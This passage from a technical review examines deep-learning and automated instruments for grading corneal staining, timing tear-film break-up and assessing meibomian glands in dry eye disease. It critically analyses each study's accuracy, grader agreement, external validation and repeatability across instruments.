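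For corneal staining, *Advances in AI-assisted quantification of dry eye indicators* (2025) describes a move towards deep learning that both outlines the cornea and finds the stain. Laboratories still use the older methods. In a 2026 rat study, *Lute-Gen® Alleviates Dry Eye Disease*, researchers outlined the cornea by hand in ImageJ, applied one brightness threshold to every photograph and calculated the percentage of the cornea that was stained. A single threshold was reasonable because they kept the exposure, dye dose and 90-second wait the same for every eye. It would work less well on photographs from several clinics with different cameras and routines.

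Researchers also disagree about what software should measure. The review *Corneal staining* suggests that dot counts may not reflect the extent and severity of damage in dry eye disease. It adds that staining can change markedly over time, which raises the question of when to grade it.

Shared rules for labelling images could settle some of these questions. In 2026, the magazine The Ophthalmologist reported on a consensus document that recommends how to classify and mark up five kinds of dry eye image, including photographs of corneal staining. If developers adopt it, different teams would at least train their programs on labels that mean the same thing.

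## Deep learning systems that grade staining and tear-film images

Developers of deep learning systems train a neural network on hundreds or thousands of images that people have already graded, rather than writing the grading rules themselves. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its grades come close to the human ones. The network can learn to handle merged patches and uneven light, which make a fixed threshold fail, and it usually removes the need to outline the cornea by hand. But because it learns from human graders, it can also pick up their habits.

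### From photograph to grade

Qu, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Fully automated grading system for the evaluation of punctate epithelial erosions*, describe a typical early system, built at a hospital in Beijing. It takes 0.58 seconds to give a photograph of a stained cornea a total on the NEI scale:

1. One network labels each pixel as cornea or background, and the program fits an ellipse to the cornea.
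2. The program divides the ellipse into the five NEI zones. The central zone is a smaller ellipse, one third as wide, and the other four zones are quarters of the ring around it.
3. It cuts out a rectangular patch around each zone and blacks out any part of the patch outside that zone.
4. Another network estimates how likely each patch is to deserve a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program takes the likeliest grade for each patch and adds the five grades to give a total out of 15.

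Qu and colleagues started with 1,046 photographs. They excluded 283 that were blurred, had an unclear corneal edge, or showed ulcers or filaments, so the system has not been tested on such images, which made up more than a quarter of the collection. They randomly divided the remaining 763 into 534 to train the networks, 76 to tune the training and 153 to test the result.

Two residents graded every zone of every photograph, and a specialist chose the final grade when they disagreed. The resulting grades were the reference standard for both training and testing.

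Because a few hundred photographs is a small number for training a network from scratch, Qu and colleagues began with networks already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained them further on photographs of eyes. They also made extra training patches by slightly shifting and resizing the outline of the cornea, and varied the brightness, contrast and colour so that the networks would depend less on exact camera conditions.

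### How closely the program matched the clinicians

| Measurement on the test photographs | Program against the reference standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of corneal outlines | 0.937 | 0.915 between the two residents |
| Patches given the correct grade | 76.5% | About 51% for always answering 0 |
| Average error per patch | 0.28 grades | Not reported for residents |
| Correlation of totals out of 15 | 0.908 | 0.781 between the two residents |
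| Limits of agreement for totals | −4.1 to 3.7 points | Not reported for residents |

Overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. An outline in the right place but 3% too narrow in every direction would score 0.94, so finding the cornea was probably not the main source of error.

The patch accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 51% of the training patches had a grade of 0. If the test patches had a similar mix, a program that always answered 0 would have been right about half the time. Most of the network's mistakes were small. It misgraded 23.5% of patches, and the average error across all patches was 0.28, so its mistakes were off by about 1.2 grades on average. It had the most trouble with grades 1 and 2.

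Qu and colleagues compare the program's correlation of 0.908 with the residents' correlation of 0.781 with each other, but the program had an easier target because a specialist had settled the disagreements in the reference standard. If the residents made independent errors of equal size, each would have a correlation of about 0.88 (the square root of 0.781) with an error-free score. The program's correlation is still slightly higher, but it had also trained on grades from the same three people.

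### What an error of four points means for a patient

Given the limits of agreement, the program's total could easily differ from the clinicians' total by 4 points. If the clinicians scored a cornea at 6, the program might score it anywhere from about 2 to 10. A total of 2 could mean a few dots in each of two zones, while a total of 10 could mean more than 30 dots in every zone. A doctor who relied on the number alone might treat a patient who scored 2 very differently from one who scored 10.

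Errors of this size could also make it hard to track a patient's eye over time. If the program's errors at two visits were independent, the total score for an unchanged eye could rise or fall by about 5.5 points. If the errors came from a lasting feature of that eye, they would largely cancel out when the two scores were compared. The study did not follow patients across visits, so it cannot show which is more likely.

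Qu's program differed from its reference standard by about as much as the ophthalmologists in the panel of 11 differed from one another (3.5 to 5.2 points, depending on severity).

As in Wolffsohn's panel, the errors in a photograph's five zones seem to have gone in the same direction. If the errors had been independent, the limits for the total would have been at most about ±2.8 points, but they were about ±3.9. Either the program or the people who set the reference standard may have graded whole photographs too high or too low.

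### Timing the break-up of the tear film

A program that measures break-up time has to find the moment when the first gap appears in the tear film. El Barche, Benyoussef and colleagues (2024), in *Automated tear film break-up time measurement for dry eye diagnosis*, tried this with slit-lamp videos from 67 patients in Brest, France, using 47 patients for development and 20 for testing. The videos ran at 60 frames per second, and each included several break-up tests.

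A person selects the part of the video between two blinks. A network then estimates the probability that each frame shows a broken tear film. The program smooths these probabilities over neighbouring frames to reduce the effect of any single odd frame, then finds the first frame where the smoothed value reaches 0.5. Dividing that frame's number by 60 gives the break-up time in seconds.

The network was trained on pairs of frames from the same test to classify each frame and to recognise whether the two showed the same state. This helped it learn from only 47 patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.870, compared with 0.771 for an ordinary network. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen frame showing a broken tear film a higher score than a randomly chosen frame showing an unbroken one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

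The program's break-up times had a correlation of 0.81 with those of an expert who examined the videos frame by frame. El Barche and colleagues report a mean error of 0.73 seconds, but two large errors make this figure hard to interpret. The program gave times of 0 and 0.57 seconds for tear films that lasted 9.81 and 11.85 seconds. Those errors total 21 seconds, enough on their own to make the average error over 20 results more than 1 second. The published mean must therefore cover more than 20 timings or allow early and late errors to cancel out.

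In both cases, the dye had not spread properly and left dark spots when the eye opened, and the program wrongly counted these as breaks. Both patients had break-up times well above the 5-second limit but would have received an abnormal result. A clinician who noticed the poor spread could have asked the patient to blink again.

The experts were also uncertain about when the film broke. Two of them labelled the development videos and could rewind freely, yet their break-up times differed by 0.36 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.31. If the differences were normally distributed, 95% would lie between about −2.2 and 2.9 seconds. El Barche and colleagues trained the network only on frames that both experts had labelled the same way. This removed some wrong labels, but probably also many of the frames around the start of the break, which matter most for timing.

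An ophthalmologist also timed the test patients live. El Barche and colleagues conclude that the program was more accurate, and their graph shows more of its errors close to zero. But they do not give the ophthalmologist's mean error or correlation, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The program performed almost the same at 30 frames per second as at the full frame rate, but at 15 the mean error rose to 2.37 seconds and the correlation fell to 0.577. It was also slow, taking about 1 second per frame, or 10 minutes for a 10-second test at the full rate.

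### Finding breaks without dye

The KOWA DR-1α films the coloured pattern that light makes when it reflects off the oil layer of the tear film, so it needs no dye. In 2023, Kikukawa and colleagues trained a network to detect tear-film breaks in these images, using 9,089 small patches from videos of 350 eyes. *Advances in AI-assisted quantification of dry eye indicators* gives the network's AUC as 0.898. On 13,471 labelled frames, the network detected 84.3% of those with a break and correctly identified 83.3% of those without one.

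These results do not guarantee accurate break-up times. If a program wrongly flags 17% of unbroken frames, and its errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of flagging at least one of the first ten. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real risk is probably lower, but a program that records break-up at the first flagged frame will tend to record it too early. Smoothing, as in El Barche's program, reduces this problem.

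In a later comparison on 307 eyes in Houston, the KOWA software gave an average break-up time of 3.1 seconds, while investigators using fluorescein and a stopwatch recorded an average of 4.8 seconds. The diagnostic limits are based on the opposite expectation, that the film breaks sooner with dye. The researchers suggest that the software may have detected small, brief gaps that people missed, but it may instead have counted other features as breaks. Three of the four researchers worked for Kowa and the fourth was a paid consultant.

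Other dye-free systems detect distortions in a reflected ring pattern. *TFM Dataset* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides 6,247 labelled frames from this kind of imaging. One network classifies the frames as clear, broken, blurred or closed-eye, another finds the rings, and a third outlines the broken areas. Together, they give the location and size of a break as well as its time.

Wan and colleagues randomly divided frames from only 15 videos into training and test sets. Nearly identical frames from one video can therefore appear in both sets, so a good test score may partly reflect training on the same eyes. Pixel accuracy would also be misleading, because breaks cover only 0.18% of the area in the full images that contain them. A program that never found a break would still label 99.82% of the pixels in those images correctly.

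### Judging a whole video

Some newer programs skip the timing and decide directly whether a patient has dry eye. *Dry eye detection based on multidimensional temporal features* (2026) describes one that Wang and colleagues developed at an eye hospital in Guangzhou, China. The program finds the tear film, selects the parts of the video where the eye is fully open and takes a frame every tenth of a second, up to 100 frames. For each frame, it combines image features extracted by a network with 94 measurements of texture, such as contrast and evenness. A final network uses the sequence to classify the patient as having dry eye or not.

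The researchers trained the program on 200 fluorescein videos and tested it on 48. It classified 92% of the test videos correctly. It detected dry eye in 86% of the patients who had it and ruled it out in 96% of those who didn't. With only 48 test videos, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

The choice of participants made the task easier than ordinary diagnosis. People in the dry eye group had symptoms and at least one abnormal test. Those in the healthy group had no symptoms, no staining and a break-up time of more than 5 seconds. Many people in a clinic fall between these groups, such as those with symptoms but normal tests. Break-up time also helped define the groups, so the program was partly recovering information the researchers had used to sort the participants.

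Wang and colleagues then tested the program on 31 more videos, which they call external, and it got 29 right. But they describe the study as single-centre and do not state that these videos came from another clinic, so the result does not establish that the program works elsewhere. Uneven dye and eyelashes caused some of its mistakes, so analysing the whole video did not solve the problem that caused errors in El Barche's program.

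### When experts disagree about the labels

All these programs need labels, and experts can disagree widely about them. Saha, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in *AI-based automated Meibomian gland segmentation, classification and reflection correction in infrared Meibography*, while building MGD-1K, a public dataset of 1,000 infrared eyelid images from 320 Korean patients. Two specialists each graded every image three times, at least a week apart, scoring the loss of gland tissue from 0 to 3.

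The specialists gave the same grade to 53.44% of the images. Kappa was only 0.20, which implies that about 42% would have matched by chance. At least one image received all four possible grades over the six readings.

Each specialist agreed more closely with their own earlier grades than with the other specialist's, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.54 for repeated grading. Much of the disagreement between them therefore seems to have come from consistent differences in how they graded. In the Düsseldorf staining study, by contrast, graders agreed with themselves about as well as with their colleagues.

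Saha and colleagues labelled each image with the average of its six grades, rounded to the nearest whole number. For 192 images, the average was exactly halfway between two grades, and they rounded it up. In 139 of these, the average was 0.5, so the label recorded some gland loss, whereas rounding down would have recorded none. A program that reproduces these labels has therefore learned the rounding rule as well as the specialists' judgement.

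The network matched 73.01% of the labels at the hospital that supplied the training images. As with Qu's residents, this figure is not directly comparable with the specialists' 53.44% agreement with each other. On 600 images from another hospital, the network's accuracy fell to 59.17%. The two other specialists who graded those images agreed with each other on 53.67% of them.

Measuring the glands avoids disagreement over grades, but people also disagree about where a gland ends. When investigators traced the glands twice, the tracings overlapped by 64.03% on average. The network's outlines overlapped with a human tracing by 67.63%. The network took 0.3 seconds per image, while tracing by hand took 12 to 25 minutes. The average share of the upper lid covered by glands was similar for the network and the investigators (25.12% and 26.23%), but their measurements of an individual lid could differ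 by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### What averaging and discussion can fix

Averaging several graders' labels reduces random errors but not errors the graders share. A majority vote among three graders can even make a label worse if one notices a faint sign and the other two miss it.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied the grading of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

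Adjudication changed the majority grade for 113 of 1,813 photographs (about 6%), making it more severe in 97 of them. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (11.9%). The specialists tended to err in the same direction, so adding more votes would not reliably have removed these errors.

The choice of reference standard also affected the comparison between the programs. For detecting moderate or worse disease in the same photographs, an older program had an AUC of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades, while a newer program scored 0.986 against both. The improvement was therefore 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the adjudicated grades.

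Discussion helped the specialists tell real damage from dust on the lens and agree on more precise boundaries between grades. For corneal staining, it could help graders decide whether a bright speck is damage or mucus. A group can still be wrong if its members share a mistake or follow the most persuasive person. But discussion is more likely to catch missed signs than Qu's method. In that method, the specialist reviewed only the grades on which the residents differed, so if both residents overlooked a few faint dots, the label stayed at 0.

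Adjudicating every image would be expensive and may not be necessary. Krause and colleagues trained their program on more than 1.6 million photographs without adjudicated grades, then tuned its settings on 3,737 adjudicated ones. A dry eye team could also train on unadjudicated grades and put most of its effort into good labels for the tuning and test images.

### How one clinic's habits become the program's

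A network trained on many labels tends to learn the average grade that graders give each kind of image. Their random mistakes partly cancel out during training, but their consistent habits do not. If everyone at one hospital gives the lower cornea a 2 where other hospitals would give it a 1, a network trained there will learn to output 2, and a test against the same hospital's grades will count that as correct.

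Testing the program at another hospital might not reveal the problem if researchers report only a correlation. They also need to report the average difference and the limits of agreement between the program's output and labels from people who did not help train it.

A network can also learn a clinic's way of taking photographs. Qu's team photographed each eye immediately after the patient blinked to spread the dye, and did not use a yellow filter. The same cornea would probably look different in a clinic that follows the advice in *TFOS DEWS III* on waiting and filters, and varying the brightness during training may not prepare a network for this difference.

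### A common standard for labelling images

The consensus document on labelling dry eye images comes from an international group of ophthalmologists, imaging specialists and AI researchers. It appeared as Intelligent Medicine's *Expert consensus on classification and annotation methods, processes, and quality control* (2025). Its rules for the five kinds of image include:

- **Oil layer:** Label its colour on a three-step scale and its thickness in seven levels, from 0 to 160 nanometres.
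- **Height of the tear strip along the lower lid:** Measure from the line where the tears meet the skin of the eyelid. Some people had wrongly used the edge of the reflected rings.
- **Tear break-up:** Follow separate labelling methods for tests with fluorescein and without it.
- **Corneal staining:** Use a four-grade scale of severity and a nine-point score that covers three regions of the cornea.
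- **Meibomian glands:** Leave out "ghost glands", the wasted remains of glands that no longer produce oil.

The group also recommends checking the annotators' qualifications, measuring their agreement with kappa, reviewing labels in several rounds and removing faulty data. The Ophthalmologist's *Standardizing AI for Dry Eye* (2026) adds that annotators should be trained and that clinics should standardize how they take images.

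Some of these rules should prevent consistent errors. For example, if one team counts ghost glands and another does not, their programs will report different amounts of gland loss even if everyone traces carefully. The quality checks are less certain to correct habits that annotators share, because annotators trained together can have a high kappa and still all grade too severely.

The two staining labels may not record whether a cornea has more than five spots, so developers who want a program to apply the 2025 diagnostic rule would also need to label individual spots.

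Training a program on images from many hospitals would make it less likely to learn patterns specific to one hospital, but privacy rules can make sharing images difficult. The group therefore recommends federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared program on its own computers and sends out only the updated settings. It also calls for large prospective tests in routine practice, because programs that perform well in research do not always perform as well in the clinic.

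### Testing programs in other hospitals

External validation can involve different patients, cameras, graders or all three. *Deep learning-based fully automated grading system for dry eye disease severity* describes an NEI grading program developed on 1,400 photographs from one hospital and tested on 94 from another. The program's correlation with the median grade of three experts was 0.868 at the first hospital and 0.863 at the second. Because the second sample was small, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.91.

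The same three experts appear to have graded the photographs from both hospitals. If so, the study tested the program on new patients and perhaps a new camera, but not against new graders. Saha's program was tested with both new patients and new graders, and its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. The two programs did different tasks, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the graders caused the fall. Researchers could test whether they did by having the specialists from each of Saha's hospitals grade both sets of images.

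FKD-CSS, a staining program published in 2025, has had a much larger test. Its developers trained it on images from 14 hospitals and tested it on 2,376 images from 23 hospitals across China. Its scores correlated with the reference grades at 0.844 to 0.899 in the external tests and 0.898 in the internal one. This is good evidence that a program trained on images from many clinics can rank staining by severity in others. It is weaker evidence that a given score represents the same severity everywhere, because scores that are all too high or too low by the same amount would not reduce the correlation, and all the hospitals were in one country.

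Programs for other measurements have also had external tests. *Artificial intelligence-assisted tear meniscus height measurement* (2025) reports that the program's measurements of the height of the tear strip had a correlation of 0.855 with the reference measurements in the original test set and 0.803 in the external one. The correlation fell slightly even though finding two edges and measuring the distance between them is a simpler task than grading staining.

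Some newer work has yet to beat a simple guess, even on its own images. *A Deep Learning Framework with Qualitative Post Hoc Explanation* reports a program that identified dry eye in slit-lamp photographs with 74% accuracy. It detected 90% of the dry eye cases, and 80% of its positive results were correct. If these figures all describe the same test images, about 80% of the images showed dry eye, so labelling every image "dry eye" would have been more accurate. The AUC of 0.80 suggests that the program could usefully distinguish images with dry eye from those without it, but that its cut-off was poorly chosen.

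### Photographing the same eye twice

External validation does not establish whether a program gives an unchanged eye the same grade in two photographs taken a minute or so apart, with the slit lamp repositioned in between. The Düsseldorf study did not test this.

None of the papers on staining or fluorescein break-up discussed here reports such a test of a deep learning program, although others may have done one. The closest is *Deep learning-based fully automated grading system for dry eye disease severity*, which compared photographs taken on different days in 50 eyes. In 44 of them (88%), the program and the reference grades agreed on whether the staining had improved or worsened. This is encouraging for following patients, but it tests whether the program can detect change. A program could get the direction right in eyes that had changed a lot and still give an unchanged eye totals that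 differ by several points.

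## Automated instruments tested by repeating the whole measurement

To test an automated instrument under clinic-like conditions, researchers have to repeat the whole measurement by realigning the camera, asking the patient to blink again and running the software on a new recording. They have done this most often with instruments that measure non-invasive break-up time.

### How the instruments time tear break-up

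These instruments record video of rings reflected off the tear film and time the first distortion after a blink. Some also average the times of all the breaks they detect across the cornea.

In *Agreement between invasive and noninvasive measurement of tear film breakup time*, Szczesna-Iskander and Llorens-Quintana (2024) used two instruments with different hardware. The Keratograph 5M projected 22 wide rings of infrared light from a large bowl and recorded 16 images per second. The Medmont E300 projected 32 narrow rings of visible light from a small cone close to the eye and recorded four images per second.

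The software also needs rules for what to ignore. *Comparing automated and manual assessments of tear break-up time* (Zeri, Rizzo and colleagues) describes the rules used by the Sirius+, an Italian instrument. It divides the reflection into sectors of equal area and follows each one. It ignores any distortion visible from the start, such as the shadow of an eyelash, and any that clears before the recording ends, such as a speck drifting past. The second rule would also exclude a real break that closed before the recording ended.

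Such rules can greatly change a result. In *The utility of software-detected non-invasive tear break-up*, Pflugfelder, Kikukawa and colleagues (2024) investigated why the KOWA DR-1α gave shorter times than fluorescein. One reason was that a spot-shaped break appeared in some eyes as soon as the lids opened. The Sirius+ would probably ignore a break that early, so the two instruments could give very different times for the same eye.

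The operator still has to align and focus the camera and explain how to blink. Szczesna-Iskander and Llorens-Quintana had found earlier that a forced blink alters the result, so they coached people to blink lightly and quickly. Drooping lashes can hide the upper rings, and moving or dry air makes tears evaporate faster. The Keratograph stops recording after about 25 seconds, so it cannot distinguish a tear film that lasts 30 seconds from one that lasts 50.

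### The Keratograph 5M in dry and healthy eyes

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Noninvasive Keratograph 5M Measurements*, Tian, Qu and colleagues (2016) tested 42 patients with dry eye disease and 42 healthy people in Beijing. Two trained examiners, in random order, measured one eye of each person on the same day, with three readings in a row to test repeatability and a 10-minute pause between measurements. The researchers kept the room dim, at 20–25°C and 30–40% humidity.

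The table gives the repeatability limit, which is the difference that 95% of pairs of readings from the same eye should stay within.

| Measurement | Group | Mean | Limit, same examiner | ICC, same examiner | Limit, different examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First break | Healthy | 7.3 s | 5.2 s | 0.75 | 4.1 s |
| First break | Dry eye | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.82 | 3.6 s |
| Average of all breaks | Healthy | 10.6 s | 5.6 s | 0.78 | 5.2 s |
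| Average of all breaks | Dry eye | 8.3 s | 4.3 s | 0.85 | 3.9 s |
| Height of the tear strip | Healthy | 0.26 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.84 | 0.14 mm |
| Height of the tear strip | Dry eye | 0.24 mm | 0.11 mm | 0.76 | 0.11 mm |

Tian and colleagues rate all of these results as good. They conclude that break-up times were more reliable in dry eyes than in healthy ones and that the height of the tear strip was less reliable. Both conclusions need qualifying. Short break-up times vary less in seconds, but the error for the first break was almost the same share of the mean in both groups (24% in dry eyes and 26% in healthy ones). For the tear strip, only the ICC was worse in dry eyes, because those eyes resembled one another more closely. The repeatability limit was smaller than in healthy eyes.

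Changing the examiner seems to have added no error, but the paper does not state whether the last column compares single readings or each examiner's average of three. Averaging three independent readings would cut the limit for the first break in dry eyes from 3.8 seconds to about 2.2. If the examiners' results were averages, the reported 3.6 seconds would therefore suggest that the change of examiner, or the time between their sessions, added error.

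Even in this carefully controlled study, the error was large enough to affect diagnosis. If a dry eye's true average is 9 seconds, nearly a quarter of single readings would be 10 seconds or more, which counts as normal.

Other researchers found the same instrument much less repeatable. *Repeatability of Non-invasive Keratograph Break-Up Time measurements obtained using Oculus Keratograph 5M* tested 80 volunteers aged 30 to 89, and the limits ranged from 9.9 to 19.8 seconds across groups. As in Beijing, results were more repeatable in groups at higher risk of dry eye. A clinic therefore cannot assume its Keratograph will perform as well as the one in Beijing.

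### Software compared with people on the same eyes

Comparing the Keratograph's ICC of 0.82 in dry eyes with DREAM's 0.53 for fluorescein would be misleading, because Tian's team repeated the test on the same day and DREAM repeated it two weeks later. The Keratograph's error in seconds was larger than DREAM's.

Three other studies allow a fairer comparison, because software and people timed the same participants over the same interval:

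- Bandlitz, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement and repeatability of four different devices*, tested 72 young adults in Switzerland, Germany and the UK. Software timed the Keratograph recordings, and an examiner timed videos from three simpler ring projectors.
- Zeri and colleagues tested 43 young adults. Software timed the Sirius+ recordings, and a researcher timed videos from two ring projectors and the fluorescein test.
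- Oehring (2026), in *Automated Videotopography for Dry Eye Diagnostics*, analysed data from 35 adults in Canada who had the Keratograph and fluorescein tests on three consecutive days, at the same time of day.

The table shows the difference that 95% of repeat results should stay within. The ranges cover several instruments, eyes or sessions.

| Study and interval | Software timing rings | People timing rings | People timing fluorescein |
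|---|---|---|---|
| Bandlitz and colleagues, two readings in one session | 13.2 s | 11.5–12.1 s | Not tested |
| Bandlitz and colleagues, two sessions at least 2 hours apart | 10.3 s | 7.8–9.8 s | Not tested |
| Zeri and colleagues, three readings in one session | 17.5–20.3 s | 10.8–19.5 s | 6.4–12.2 s |
| Oehring, three days | 8.8 s | Not tested | 9.3 s |

Software did not give clearly more repeatable results in any of the three studies. In Zeri's study, fluorescein looks best mainly because its times were shorter. As a share of the mean, its error was 30–47%, compared with 41–53% for the Sirius+. In Oehring's study, the ICC between days was 0.63 for the Keratograph's first break and 0.67 for fluorescein, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

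None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of automation. The instruments differed in their rings and lighting as well as in whether a person or software did the timing. Both studies that used fluorescein always used it last, when the earlier tests might already have disturbed the tear film. Oehring's participants were mostly contact lens wearers, and the data date from 2012. But software had no visible advantage, and it should have had one if human timing were the main source of error.

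The Keratograph measured the height of the tear strip more consistently between days than a person using a scale in the slit lamp, with an ICC of 0.73 compared with 0.40.

### Why automatic timing helps so little

Zeri and colleagues' second experiment suggests an explanation. They chose 85 Sirius+ recordings, and two observers timed each one three times in a row, then did the same again 15 days later. One observer had more than 20 years of clinical experience and the other had less than a year.

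When the same videos were timed again, the repeatability limits were only 1.9 to 2.4 seconds. Some of the improvement came from choosing clear recordings in which the tear film broke within 17 seconds. But even relative to the mean, the error was only 10–13%, compared with 34–56% when the researchers made new recordings with the ring projectors and a person timed them. If the typical errors were 12% and 42%, inconsistent reading would account for less than a tenth of the variance between recordings. The rest would come from the tear film and how the operator captured it, which software can't correct by timing the break more consistently.

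Reading probably contributes somewhat more than this. The observers could remember where the tear film had broken, and their times became shorter when they watched again. They also timed the break differently, with the experienced observer averaging 7.5 seconds and the other 6.3. Poor images, such as those in Mizukami's smartphone videos, would make reading harder.

The software's average time for the 85 recordings was 6.6 seconds, between the two observers' averages. Zeri and colleagues call its 0.3-second difference from the overall human average clinically negligible. That is fair for the group average, but the difference could be larger for individual recordings. Given the published correlation of 0.90 and the spread of the times, the limits of agreement would be roughly −3.4 to 2.8 seconds.

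Automatic and manual timings agreed far less when they came from separate recordings. In the Spanish study of novice examiners, Casares-Lopez and colleagues also used one topographer for both methods, but with separate recordings. The ICC was 0.00, and the limits of agreement ran from about −20 to 29 seconds. Automatic timing classified 39% of the volunteers as normal, compared with 74% for the students' timing.

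Casares-Lopez and colleagues took only one automatic reading per person because they assumed that the examiner's experience does not influence it, which their study could not test. A student who focuses the instrument badly or gives unclear instructions about blinking can affect an automatic reading too. The disagreement could also have come from the software or from changes in the tear film between recordings.

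### Manual steps in an automated instrument

Some measurements on these instruments still depend on a person after the image is taken. *Intra- and interobserver reliability of ocular surface analyzer LacryDiag* (Kos, Cigić and colleagues, 2024) tested a French instrument on 30 healthy eyes in Zagreb. Two observers each made and analysed five sets of measurements, 30 minutes apart. The study did not test the instrument's automatic measurement of break-up time.

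| Measurement | What the observer does | Agreement with own readings | Agreement between observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the oil layer (kappa) | Matches a video to a seven-step chart | 0.80 and 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Height of the tear strip (ICC) | Places markers at three points along it | 0.86 and 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Loss of meibomian glands (ICC) | Turns the lid out, adjusts the light and outlines the gland area | 0.96 and 0.97 | 0.41 |

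The gland results show that an observer's consistent habits can still affect a measurement when software calculates it. Each observer got nearly the same result every time, but one averaged 21.6% gland loss and the other 28.7%. The software calculated the loss only after the observer had taken the photograph and drawn the outline. Kos and colleagues found that a blurred photograph with a bright reflection made the loss look greater. With only 30 eyes, the estimate of agreement between observers is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.72).

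One observer's average tear strip height was 0.196 millimetres and the other's was 0.243. The software's limit for a normal height is 0.20 millimetres, so the average healthy eye fell just below it for one observer and above it for the other. Kos and colleagues conclude that the instrument is reliable for the tear strip and the glands, but they also recommend that the same experienced observer always do the follow-up, which implies that the instrument does not eliminate variation between observers.

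### Repeatable on one machine, different on another

A clinic can follow a patient for years with an instrument that has a constant error, as long as it never switches instruments. Two instruments are interchangeable only if they give nearly the same result for the same eye.

The Medmont E300 and the Keratograph 5M do not appear to be interchangeable. NZ Optics, a trade magazine, reported on a University of Auckland study of 134 people in which the E300 gave significantly longer times, possibly because its eyepiece shields the eye from the surrounding air. The E300's readings also varied more, both between people and within the same person. The two instruments were about equally good at identifying people with other signs and symptoms of dry eye, so either could be useful if a clinic used it consistently.

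Szczesna-Iskander and Llorens-Quintana found the opposite in 33 people, with the E300's times averaging 3.9 seconds shorter than the Keratograph's. They point out that the Auckland room was air-conditioned and theirs was not, so shielding the eye may have mattered more in Auckland. That would explain why the E300's times were not longer in their study, but not why they were shorter. Because the difference changed direction between the two studies, a clinic could not safely convert one instrument's times into the other's by adding a fixed number of seconds.

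The two readings of individual eyes also differed widely. Among eyes whose readings averaged less than 10 seconds, the limits of agreement ran from 8.3 seconds shorter on the E300 to 5.2 seconds longer. Agreement was worse for longer times.

Similar averages can hide differences of this kind. In Bandlitz's study, the median times on the four instruments were all between 10.1 and 11.1 seconds, and the researchers concluded that the instruments were interchangeable if the same 24-second maximum applied to all of them. But the 95% range for differences between the Keratograph and the other instruments extended nearly 10 seconds either side of the average difference. Much of that could be variation between readings, since repeated Keratograph readings differed by about as much. Whatever the cause, an individual patient's time could differ by several seconds from one instrument to another.

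*Reliability, repeatability, and accordance between three different corneal diagnostic imaging devices* (Garcia-Terraza, Jimenez-Collado and colleagues, 2022) compared break-up times on the LacryDiag, Keratograph 5M and Antares. The average was 10.4 seconds on the LacryDiag and 12.6 on each of the other two. The LacryDiag was always used last, so the earlier tests may have shortened its times. Garcia-Terraza and colleagues call the LacryDiag the most reproducible for break-up time, but they base this on the spread between people divided by the mean, so an instrument that gave everyone the same time would score best. Their ICCs compared left eyes with right eyes, so the study did not test whether any of the instruments would give the same result if the same eye were measured again.

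A 2025 study from China, *Agreement and repeatability of ocular surface function* (Su, Yu and colleagues), had much better results. It compared the Keratograph 5M with the S390L Firefly, a slit lamp that projects rings, in 44 people with healthy eyes. The limits of agreement between the instruments for the time to the first break were −2.7 to 2.6 seconds. Su and colleagues suggest that instruments with similar numbers of rings and fast cameras are more likely to agree.

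Readings from the two instruments agreed more closely with each other (an ICC of 0.96) than repeated readings from either instrument did (0.92 for the Keratograph and 0.89 for the S390L). This would be surprising for single readings, because random errors in both instruments should make their results differ. It could have happened if the researchers averaged repeated readings before comparing the instruments. One experienced doctor did all the tests, and none of the participants came from a dry eye clinic, so the result needs confirming in patients.

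### What a 10-second limit means

Because the 2025 diagnostic rule applies the same 10-second limit to every dye-free instrument, it is stricter in clinics whose instruments read shorter.

Chan, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular surface parameters repeatability and agreement*, compared the Keratograph 5M with an Italian instrument called the IDRA in 108 people in Hong Kong. The median time to the first break in the tear film was 9.3 seconds on the Keratograph and 5.6 on the IDRA. Just over half the participants were below the limit on the Keratograph, and more than three-quarters were below it on the IDRA. Chan and colleagues point out that a clinic using the IDRA is more likely to diagnose dry eye disease.

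Different versions of one manufacturer's instrument can also give different results. Earlier research cited by Tian and colleagues found average tear break-up times of 4.3 seconds in healthy eyes and 2.0 seconds in dry eyes on the older Keratograph 4. Bandlitz and colleagues report that the same research proposed a limit of 2.65 seconds for that model. Under a 10-second limit, nearly all the healthy eyes would have been classified as abnormal.

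Even on the Keratograph 5M, many healthy people fall below 10 seconds. The healthy group in Beijing averaged 7.4 seconds to the first break in the tear film, and the median in Su's healthy participants was 8.0 seconds. Without symptoms, these people would not be diagnosed with dry eye disease. But if someone's eyes are sore for another reason, a clinician who misses that reason could wrongly diagnose dry eye disease because of a short break-up time.

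Tests with and without dye also need different limits. In *Comparing Non-Invasive and Fluorescein Tear Break-Up Time*, Cairns, McNeely and colleagues analysed results from 379 people at a Belfast clinic who were considering surgery to correct their eyesight. Without dye, the median time to the first break was 12.5 seconds in right eyes and 14.2 in left eyes. With fluorescein dye, it was 7 seconds in right eyes and 6 in left eyes. A 10-second limit for both tests would have classed at least three-quarters of the eyes as abnormal with dye, compared with between a quarter and a half without it. A diagnosis of dry eye could change the advice these patients receive on whether to have surgery.

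The lower limit of 5 seconds for fluorescein reduces this mismatch in proportions, because no more than a quarter of the Belfast eyes were below it. But the two tests could still identify different people. The difference between their results was larger in people with longer break-up times, so subtracting a fixed number of seconds would not make the results equivalent.

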